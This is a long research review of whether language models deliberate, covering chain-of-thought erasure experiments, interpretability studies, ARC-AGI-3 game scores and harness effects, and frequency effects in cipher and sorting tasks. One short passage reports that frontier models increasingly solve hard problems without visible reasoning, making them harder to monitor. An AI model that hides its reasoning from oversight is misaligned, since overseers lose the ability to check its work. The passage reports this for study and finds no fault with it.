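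The same gap appears in larger models. He and colleagues put the rotation task into words for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, and included a table of what each rotation does to each orientation. With its full chain of thought, the largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight. Without the chain, or with filler in its place, no Qwen3 model got more than 3% right, even with four rotations. But a two-layer network trained for the task can track eight rotations. Qwen3-32B has far more layers but lacked practice in tracking rotations without written steps.

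He and colleagues then erased the chains of thought of four reasoning models on mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. These drops are partly due to the models having learned to write at length before answering, which they could no longer do.

Experiments suggest that a model reaches its answer gradually as it writes, rather than settling it before it starts, as some critics suspect. On the AIME problems, He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chain and forced an answer. It was right 33% of the time, and the correct answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60% and 68%. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain lowered the score by at most 4.5 points.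 By then one of the sentences usually contained the answer and the model only had to find it, so the small drop doesn't show that the order of the steps is unimportant.

### What models work out silently

A model can take more than one step without writing anything down, though the number is bounded. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, where they work. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Working this out takes two lookups, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, but a model might instead have memorised the sentence.

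To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for the network from millions of "features", which each tend to be active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features activated which others, then tested the result on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence wouldn't have changed its answer this way, so this model must have used the state as an intermediate result.

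They also found a more direct association between Dallas and Austin operating alongside the two-step route. This suggests how the depth limit could be connected with unfamiliar prompts. The limit is on the number of steps, so a long problem can exceed it even if its type is very common, while a bizarre question that takes one step doesn't. But if a question is familiar, the model can recall in one step what it would otherwise need several steps to work out. When the combination of facts is rarer, the model has to carry out more of the steps itself, so it reaches its limit sooner.

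In the second example, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a target word for a rhyme before writing the line, then wrote towards it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with a line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise and pick a rhyme when it got to the last word. Suppressing these features and activating a different word changed how the line ended, but only if the researchers did this at the line break.

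Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their methods gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the examples as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't estimate how common they are. Deliberation is also too strong a word for what the examples show. The Dallas example shows two dependent steps, and the rhyme example shows several candidate words active at once, but in neither case did the model reject an answer because it had failed a check.

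In *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, Jennifer Hu and Michael Franke gave models questions that suggest a tempting wrong answer and did not let them write any intermediate steps. They used the logit lens, a technique that reads off the answer the network would give if it stopped at a particular layer. The early layers favoured the tempting answer, even when the final answer was correct. One could describe this as overriding a first impulse within a single pass, but it might equally be that information builds up from layer to layer and the tempting answer needs less of it. Hu and Franke call some of their evidence suggestive and ask for more work on the mechanism.

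Since then, frontier models have increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

A change of design could also add steps without writing. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* describes an architecture called recurrent depth in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In this design, also known as a looped transformer, a model runs the same layers several times before it produces an answer. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, was more cautious and wrote of "architecture rumors". Loops add depth, but He and colleagues show that a fixed number of loops still has a fixed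 limit. Only a number of loops that grows with the problem would remove that limit.

The extra depth also seems modest. According to Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, most of the growth since GPT-4 in what models can work out without written steps must come from better use of the layers, which fits the link to pretraining. Raschka says newer models also write less because they make fewer mistakes and so backtrack less. A short chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the model did the rest of the reasoning silently.

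### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers were using written steps before the theory explained them. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" for tasks such as adding long numbers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that large models would write similar steps without further training if the prompt contained a few worked examples, and called this chain of thought. The next advance was to train models to produce their own chains. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the first results to convince him this would scale came in mid-2023.

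Psychologists use the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, to tell fast and slow thinking apart in people. Its questions are easy to work out but immediately suggest a wrong answer. Michal Kosinski used questions of this kind in the study described earlier, which he carried out with the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff and the psychologist Sarah Fabi.

Take the question about the lilies, which double every day and cover the lake on day 10. On day t they cover

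2^(t − 10)

of the lake. Half is 2⁻¹, so t = 9. A quicker way is to go back one day from the full lake, which halves the area. The tempting answer, day 5, gives 2⁻⁵, or about 3% of the lake, so a single check would rule it out.

The right answer takes one dependent step, which fits in a forward pass, so a lack of depth can't explain why GPT-3 failed on more than 95% of these questions. The instruction to use algebra must have helped in some other way. The simplest explanation is that it makes the model write an equation where it would have written "5 days", and once the equation is written, "9" is a more probable continuation than it was before. On this account, for long problems writing supplies steps that one pass has no room for, while for short ones it delays the answer and changes which answer is most likely.

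According to Reese, Kosinski took ChatGPT's success when it could not reason in steps as a sign that its intuitions may be better than people's. But the lily question is one of the best-known puzzles of its kind, and a larger body of training text will contain more copies of it, along with the answer. A correct immediate answer could therefore come from a better sense of doubling or from familiarity with the puzzle. Kosinski said that the earliest models, GPT-1 and GPT-2, "couldn't really understand what was going on", so their mistakes are weak evidence about whether models can resist a tempting wrong answer.

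### People under time pressure

Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, tested whether deliberation in people is either on or off, as the contrast between fast and slow thinking suggests. Participants learned about a machine with five lights in a row. Each light either always matched its neighbour or was always its opposite. Participants practised on neighbouring pairs until they got at least 15 out of 16 right twice in a row, then answered 40 questions about all pairs, including lights they had never seen together. One group of 81 people had five seconds per question, and another group of 81 had no time limit.

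With a time limit, people's accuracy fell by a similar amount for pairs at every distance, and slightly more for neighbouring pairs, where it had been highest. Prystawski and Goodman had expected the limit to prevent people from reasoning, so that they would still do well on the neighbouring pairs they had practised but would have to guess on distant ones.

The results look more like hurried reasoning in steps. Suppose a person makes a mistake at each step with probability p. Because a light is either on or off, two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. Over n steps the probability of this is

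½ × (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)

With p = 0.1, accuracy is 90% for one step and about 70% for four. Time pressure would raise p and so lower accuracy at all distances, but accuracy on distant pairs would not fall straight to 50%.

To show one way this pattern could arise, Prystawski and Goodman trained small eight-layer transformers on the neighbouring pairs. They had the models predict every light between the given one and the target, but sometimes read the predictions from an early layer, which reduced the computation per step without changing the number of steps. Predictions from layer 4 resembled those of people in a hurry, and predictions from layer 6 resembled those of people who could take their time.

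The experiment has limits. Unlike the lilies problem, the lights task had no tempting answer for people to hold back. Prystawski and Goodman acknowledge that careful reasoning cut off by the deadline might produce the same results. The researchers also laid out the right path for the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would work in steps without that guidance. But at least for people, a wrong answer is poor evidence that no deliberation took place, because they may have gone through every step and made a mistake in one.

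### When more reasoning makes answers worse

If models failed simply because they deliberate too little, more deliberation should help or at worst do nothing. But deliberation can make people worse at some tasks. Someone who tries to describe a face, for example, may become worse at recognising it. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues found that chain of thought also lowers models' accuracy on several tasks where thinking makes people worse. The largest drop was on judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden pattern, which people do better by feel than by analysis. OpenAI's o1-preview scored up to 36 percentage points lower on this task than GPT-4o did when answering directly. On other tasks, where thinking hurts people for reasons that don't apply to models, such as a small working memory, writing out steps didn't lower models' accuracy.

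Training a model to be more analytical can also make it worse at some tasks. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) compiled 2,000 questions, each with one intuitive and one analytical answer. They made the answers about the same length so that a model could not just learn to write more, then trained versions of Meta's Llama-3 to prefer one style or the other. With one training method, the analytical version gained 7 points on addition and subtraction problems but lost nearly 7 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require everyday knowledge.

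The loss on StrategyQA almost disappeared with a different training method, which produced the same gain in arithmetic. Asking the original model to reason step by step also made hardly any difference on either test. So the loss seems to come more from how the model learned its analytical style than from the written steps. On nearly all their tests, Ziabari and colleagues did better by choosing between the versions for each question than by always using the analytical one. They took the answer from whichever version was more certain and more consistent in its choice of words.

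Longer reasoning can also cause errors. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues had models reason at increasing length on several tasks, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers. Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant details as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better but tended to treat a question as the famous problem it resembled. The second result is stronger evidence against the deliberation hypothesis, because it is the same mistake as in the feathers question, and the extra steps led the models back to the familiar answer instead of correcting it.

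These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still lose accuracy when they write more. Writing more is also a poor sign that a model is thinking better. According to Wallstreetcn's account of Raschka's analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than the related model Sol to reach similar performance.

### Which reading survives?

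The absence reading, on which models have no deliberative process, is right only in one narrow case. A single forward pass can't carry out an unlimited number of dependent steps, and if the standard conjectures hold, no amount of training will change that. But one pass can carry out several steps, and a model that writes can use many passes. The chains that He and colleagues erased helped produce the answers, and a model that solves most AIME problems with its chain and hardly any without it has some way of working through them. So for models that write out their reasoning, the absence reading is false about serial computation.

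The trigger reading fits GPT-3 very well, because a short instruction was enough and the lily question needed no more depth than the model already had. It explains less about reasoning models, which start writing out steps without encouragement. A reasoning model that fails after thousands of tokens clearly did start, but it may not have started checking, since a model can write many steps without comparing any of them with the question. Experiments that raise the reasoning effort on puzzle games and elementary questions test this more directly than the cognitive reflection test can.

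The training-bound reading is therefore the most plausible for current models. He and colleagues repeatedly found limits tighter than the theory requires. Their networks could have combined two rotations per written step but didn't learn to, and Qwen3-32B couldn't silently track four rotations, though a far smaller network could track eight. Silent reasoning also improves with pretraining, which suggests that it too depends on what a model has learned. Even o1, which writes long chains of reasoning, decodes simple ciphers more reliably when the hidden message is a likely sentence. None of this settles how far learned deliberation carries over to problems unlike those it was learned on, and whether the training-bound reading is right depends on that.

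## What happened when models were given puzzle games without instructions?

A model may reason well about a problem only because it has practised that kind of problem. To test whether its deliberation also helps with other kinds, researchers need problems that are new to it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released 135 such problems, called ARC-AGI-3. They are short computer games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

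### The games and the score

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours at each turn, and either presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The designers used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Players need only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block one another. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

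Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. So the 100% human score that ARC Prize (2026) announced means that some untrained people can solve each game. A typical person would probably not finish them all. The official scores for commercial models come from 55 "semi-private" games that developers don't get to see. Another 25 games are public and easier.

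The score depends on how many actions the model needs to finish a level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

The human number is roughly that of the middle performer among the people who finished that level. If that person took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. The foundation caps the score for a level at 115%, gives later levels more weight, and stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions.

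A low score can therefore mean that a model finished few levels or that it finished many but took too many actions. A model that completed every level of every game but needed 3.6 times as many actions as the human would score just under 8%.

### From under 1% to 100%

In the spring, every frontier model scored below 1%. The table gives some of the official results since then, from two set-ups. In the standard one, a model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

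| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March–April | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

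ARC Prize's *Results* gives the July scores, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives those for GPT-6 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the last three models' standard scores from the results the foundation published on 4 December. Fable 5.2's 97.7% almost certainly comes from a set-up that keeps reasoning, since it scored 81.2% in the standard one.

Many smaller models still score poorly on the games. In October, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2, where a model infers a rule from examples, but only 2.6% on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but reached 72.4% on the games. The set-ups may have differed, but inferring a rule from given examples is evidently a different skill from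 finding one by experiment.

A system can also score above zero on games like these by trial and error, without reasoning in words. The company Tufa Labs won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.6%, which isn't directly comparable with the scores from March because the preview used different games. Its system was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. A score alone is therefore weak evidence for or against deliberation.

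### What the models did wrong

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 runs and the reasoning the two models wrote. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, a model most often noticed correctly what an action did but never worked out how the game as a whole functioned. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never concluded that it had to line up the container first and then dip it to copy the target picture.

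Opus 4.7 had the facts it needed but didn't combine them to reach that conclusion. Doing so takes one or two dependent steps, far fewer than these models can write out, so a limit on serial computation can't explain the failure. There was also no tempting wrong answer to mislead it.

Other runs look more like the feathers riddle. The models repeatedly mistook new games for Tetris, Breakout, Pong, Sokoban or other games they knew from training, and then used their actions to follow rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a paddle and ball. The surface-cue explanation fits this well, because a row of blocks at the top of the screen is associated with Breakout in the training data.

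But GPT-5.5 began the sentence proposing Breakout with "Then again", so it was already weighing one idea against another. It lacked a good idea, or a habit of testing ideas before acting on them. This fits the training-bound reading of the deliberation hypothesis, according to which models deliberate, but only in patterns they have learned.

### Could the models read the board?

ARC Prize argues that misreading the grid, which would make a model fail however well it reasoned, did not cause the models' failures. It cites a set-up that a team at Duke University built around Opus 4.6, which let the model run Python code to search and process its record of earlier boards. With this set-up, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

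The foundation concludes that models can read the boards if they have the right strategy, and that hand-built set-ups work on games their designers know but not on new ones. The first conclusion is not very secure because code can do much of the reading for the model. The second is not very secure either, because the three games that the foundation lists as available to the researchers include neither TR87 nor BP35. The contrast between those two games may only show that the set-up happened to suit one of two new games.

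Other experiments suggest that reading the board was a large part of the problem. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official games, cleared every level of all five. The translation was imperfect because some of the puzzles are spatial, and the public games are easier than the official ones. Even so, the model could discover unstated rules when it didn't have to find objects in a grid of 4,096 cells.

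In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how the format of the board affects scores. In their puzzles, the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover which paths count as valid. Their main score works much like that of ARC-AGI-3 and covers the first five levels of 17 private games. Models normally got the board as text with a legend. When the researchers replaced this with a raw grid like the one in ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0 and Kimi K3 from 24.6 to 8.7, while Opus 5 barely changed, from 30.6 to 30.3. So for models released before Opus 5, a good share of the failures on such games probably had nothing to do with deliberation.

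### Forgetting between moves

The set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol's official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. This put the model in much the same position as a chess player who, after each move, forgets everything except a page of notes. Such a player could think hard about each move and still lose.

OpenAI ran Sol again with two changes, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and when the record grew too long, it summarised the older parts instead of cutting them off as the official set-up did. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it scored 13.3% on those games in the official set-up, so the gain was about threefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats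 Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Sol's official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, but both of those scores come from the semi-private games, so the comparison doesn't show a fivefold gain or that Sol was better than Opus 5.

Chollet accepted settings of this kind, provided that they are open to every customer and that nobody developed them for the test. ARC Prize then made a much cleaner comparison by testing GPT-6 Astra both ways on the same semi-private games. Keeping the reasoning raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort, and from 38.6% to 98.4% at medium effort. The weights, games and effort were the same in each comparison, so Astra scored lower in the standard set-up because it lacked information from earlier moves.

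Losing information is a different fault from failing to deliberate, but it can cut deliberation short. Working out a game takes many moves, and each guess builds on earlier results, so a model can't finish its reasoning if the set-up deletes them. If Astra had no process for using those results, restoring them would have helped it little. Its jump to 98% is therefore strong evidence against the absence reading, on which models have no deliberative process at all.

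The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from recovered reasoning and how much from recovered facts, such as what the third key does. To separate them, researchers would have to keep a full log of boards and actions but delete everything the model had thought about them. Alexis Fox, who led the Duke team, and her co-authors came close with the approach that won first place for papers in December. According to Faisal, it gives the model a complete history of what it saw and did. But it also makes a second change by letting the model search that history with code.

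Forgetting explains much less of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance. Even when it kept its reasoning, it fell more than 60 points short of a full score on the easier public games. Five weeks later, Astra almost reached the maximum on harder games with the same kind of memory. The difference must come from how the models reason, how they read a grid or what they practised in training.

### More effort per move

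Raising the reasoning effort without changing the prompt is one test that should help distinguish between the explanations. With notes only, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort, 54.8% at high, 59.3% at the next setting and 62.7% at maximum. Going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points, whereas it should have made little difference if models had no deliberative process.

However, effort made almost no difference when Astra's reasoning was kept, with scores between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The simplest explanation is that extra effort made up for lost memory, because a model that must reconstruct the game from its notes before each move does so better if it can write more. These scores are also so close to the maximum that any other benefit of effort would be hard to detect.

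The lower settings don't follow the pattern either. With notes only, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with reasoning switched off. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private writes more of its working into its notes, which carry over to the next move. If that guess is right, scores at these settings depended more on what the model kept between moves than on how much it reasoned.

Because the score is squared, the gain may also overstate the change in behaviour. If Astra had finished the same levels at both settings, it would have needed only about 22% fewer actions at maximum effort to raise its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. The full test cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum, because thinking longer about each move let Astra make fewer moves. So part of the gain probably came from more careful planning on levels that Astra could already solve.

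### Forcing a model to test its guesses

Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure without changing the model. Their set-up, Schema, makes a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and correct any errors before planning a route to the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the 25 public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official set-up and 38.3% with its reasoning kept.

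Schema forces a model to hold back each guess until it passes a check, as deliberation requires. Other successful set-ups have the same rule. Retrodict, on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, requires each guess to account for the recorded history before the model can take another action, and it reached 99.9% on the public games. These results favour the trigger reading, which holds that models can deliberate but often don't start. Sol could carry out every part of the procedure once something outside the model set the order.

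There are reasons to discount the numbers somewhat. Anyone who designs a set-up can study the public games first, and Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which Sol scored below 80 at higher effort and kept the better result. Code also lets a model win with little thought. When Ning and colleagues tried a different set-up with code, Prime-Agent, on their private puzzles, Opus 5's score rose from 30.6 to 68.1. The score was 55.3 when they excluded levels on which the code submitted at least three paths in one turn and used the game's response to find the right one. It was 4.4 when they counted only levels on which Opus 5 produced the winning moves without code. The last figure underestimates the model's own ability, because later levels often built on earlier programs. But a program that searches through paths doesn't start from a first answer, so its success doesn't show that the model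 resisted one.

### Had the games become familiar?

By July, developers had known the format of ARC-AGI-3 for months, so a secret game could still be familiar to a model. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, a developer can have a model invent tasks of the same type, solve them and check the solutions, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, the private ones resemble something the model has practised. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or by accident. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the numbers that stand for colours in those puzzles, although the prompt included neither their meaning nor the name of the benchmark.

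Opus 5 is the clearest case for this suspicion. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 1.5% on the official games, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, while Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize credits the gain to stronger logical reasoning, and noted that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format was public, and that it gained far less on Witness, whose games are private. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have discovered them by experiment. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though the scores don't show what Anthropic trained on.

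In figures that Ning and colleagues published in September, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 19 points when the models got the raw grid, but by only 8 when they got the board as text. Much of Opus 5's improvement on such games therefore came from reading grids better. Either practice with ARC-AGI-3's format or a general improvement in perception would produce that.

GPT-6 Astra scored 27.6 on the private Witness games and solved 23% of the levels. A run ends at the first level a model fails, so the levels it never reached also count against it. Witness gives models a rule notebook and a record of recent attempts but doesn't keep their reasoning, so 62.7% is a fairer ARC-AGI-3 score for comparison than 99.9%. Even allowing for the different games and human players, Astra was considerably less impressive on hidden-rule puzzles that were not a public target.

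Ning and colleagues also found that Opus 5's main difficulty was discovering the rules. On eight public Witness games, with extended thinking switched off, it scored 59.9. General advice about observing and testing hypotheses raised this to 63.6, and a statement of the true rules raised it to 97.8. Once it knew the rules, it could plan and carry out a solution almost perfectly. Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker model, gained only 2 points from the rules, so it evidently had trouble with planning and carrying out solutions as well.

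Practice on one genre of game can also improve a model's performance on other kinds of tasks. When Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 22 Witness games, its score on the private games, which have different rules, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 points across four outside tests of finding rules and testing hypotheses, including one on deciphering invented codes. So even if much of Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice with similar games, it could still have become somewhat better at working out rules it had never seen.

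## Do errors increase when the task or the answer was rare in training?

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much Opus 5 was trained on puzzle games. But for simpler tasks, such as decoding a cipher or sorting a list, researchers can estimate how often each version of the task occurs in public web text and compare how well models do on common and rare versions. If the frequency explanation is right, models should do worse on the rarer version even when both require the same steps.

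In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do worse when the task is rare or the right answer is an improbable piece of text. They derived this from the way developers train models. The models learn to predict each token of web text from the ones before it, which is called autoregression, so they should make characteristic errors when people use them for something else. McCoy and colleagues expected this even for tasks with only one right answer, where the answer's probability doesn't affect whether it is correct.

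They claim only that some cases are harder for a model than others, not that models can't do the harder ones. A better prompt that raises every score therefore doesn't refute the claim, but equal scores on common and rare cases would, unless those scores are close to 0% or 100%.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode a message, you count back 13 places from each letter, whatever the message is about.

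McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used software to make the sentences less probable by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, producing "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words to make a third, even less probable set. When GPT-4 was given encoded versions to decode, it got 51% of the ordinary sentences right but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

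GPT-4 showed the same pattern when reversing a list of words. It got 97% right when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was a jumble. Splitting text into tokens makes letters hard for a model to access, but that can't explain this gap, because reversing a list only involves moving whole words. It is also unlikely to explain the cipher result, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a sample of 1,000 words.

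In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues extended the tests from two models to five and examined the errors more closely. They changed one word in an ordinary sentence to get "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", then encoded it with a cipher. GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". The encoded words, "punagrq" and "punatrq", differ by one letter. On such sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

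Improbable inputs reduced accuracy much less than improbable answers did. GPT-4 encoded likely sentences with 21% accuracy and unlikely ones with 11%, and on most other tasks the input's probability made little or no difference. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out if it hasn't learned them. These results count against the view that unfamiliar prompts are themselves the problem, since unusual questions with ordinary answers usually caused few extra errors on these tasks.

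### Common and rare tasks

People use a shift of 13 in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. In C4, a public collection of web text, it is over 100 times more common than a shift of 12, which is no more complicated. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also common, because 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these three shifts, and less than 3% with any of the other 22.

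Comparing 13 with 12 may be unfair, because a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer with 13 but not with 12. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or back gives the same result. But this can't explain why GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3 but 2% with a shift of 2, since direction matters for all three. The amount of counting can't explain it either, since a shift of 2 requires less counting than a shift of 3.

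Sorting tasks control better for difficulty. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in C4. With numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which are mentioned about equally often in web text. This suggests that the gap with words is due to rarity rather than to sorting backwards being harder.

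GPT-4 made more errors on a rare version of a task even when it differed only slightly from the common version. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that start with a vowel. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common variant and 23% into a rare one.

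All of these frequencies are estimates from public text, and some are based on very few examples. In the Pile, another public collection, McCoy and colleagues found 68 examples of the most common Pig Latin variant and 8 of the rarest. Contrary to what their estimates would predict, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents, with fewer forum posts and more explanations of ciphers. That is plausible, but as long as the training text is secret, researchers can explain away any such exception in this way.

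Some models depended less on frequency than others. Claude 3 decoded some of the rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, although it too did best with a shift of 13.

### Why probability matters when only one answer fits

McCoy and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine evidence with prior expectations:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

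The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the prompt, and the second measures how probable the answer is as a piece of text. If a model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every answer but the correct one, so the second wouldn't matter. But a model's decoding is noisy, so several answers seem to fit to some extent, and the more probable ones have an advantage.

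Suppose a model is choosing between "changed" and "chanted", and the rest of the sentence makes "changed" 20 times more likely. If the model decodes the letters poorly, so that they favour "chanted" by only 3 to 1, the odds for "chanted" are 3 to 20, a probability of 3/23, or 13%. If it decodes the letters better, so that they favour "chanted" by 200 to 1, the odds are 200 to 20 and the probability rises to 91%.

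If the sentence had instead made "chanted" 20 times more likely, its probability would have been 98% with the poor decoding and nearly 100% with the good one. Better decoding thus cuts the difference between a likely and an unlikely word from 85 percentage points to 9. But it doesn't remove the source of the difference. The preference for "changed" is just as strong, and it will determine the answer again on the next word that the model decodes badly.

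McCoy and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token every time. Under this rule, the model in this example gets "chanted" right only if the letters favour it by more than 20 to 1, and its accuracy over many sentences depends on how often the evidence is that strong. When there is hardly any evidence, the output depends almost entirely on the preference for probable text. GPT-4 decoded one message with a shift of 10 as Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, when the correct answer was a sentence about a university professor. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models behave much as a system that calculated the two factors would, not that models actually calculate them.

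This account and the deliberation hypothesis could both be right. Frequency explains why "changed" is the first candidate, but not why the model fails to check it by encoding it again, which would show that the fifth letter is wrong. That check would supply very strong evidence against "changed", far more than 200 to 1. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people, but they suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than models because they can use working memory and explicit reasoning, which is close to the deliberation hypothesis.

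When prompted to decode ciphers step by step, GPT-4 became substantially more accurate, but it still did better on common shifts and likely sentences. If models could deliberate and only needed a prompt to start, these differences should have nearly disappeared.

### What changed with a reasoning model

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran a stronger test in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, giving some of the same tasks to a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On the cipher with a shift of 13, the model decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable ones.

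Both figures are far better than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. A small difference in accuracy per word can produce a gap this large, because a sentence counts as correct only if every word is. In the example above, good decoding gave an unlikely word a 91% chance. Ten such words in a row would all be right only about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰), while ten likely words would almost always all be right.

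Rare tasks gave o1 much less trouble. It scored about the same on the common and rare versions of each of five tasks, including the shifts of 13 and 12. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, whereas GPT-4 scored 76% and 3%.

Scores this close to 100% could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort lists in which every word began with "i" and decode less probable sentences. On these harder versions, o1 did better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse, and better at decoding with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

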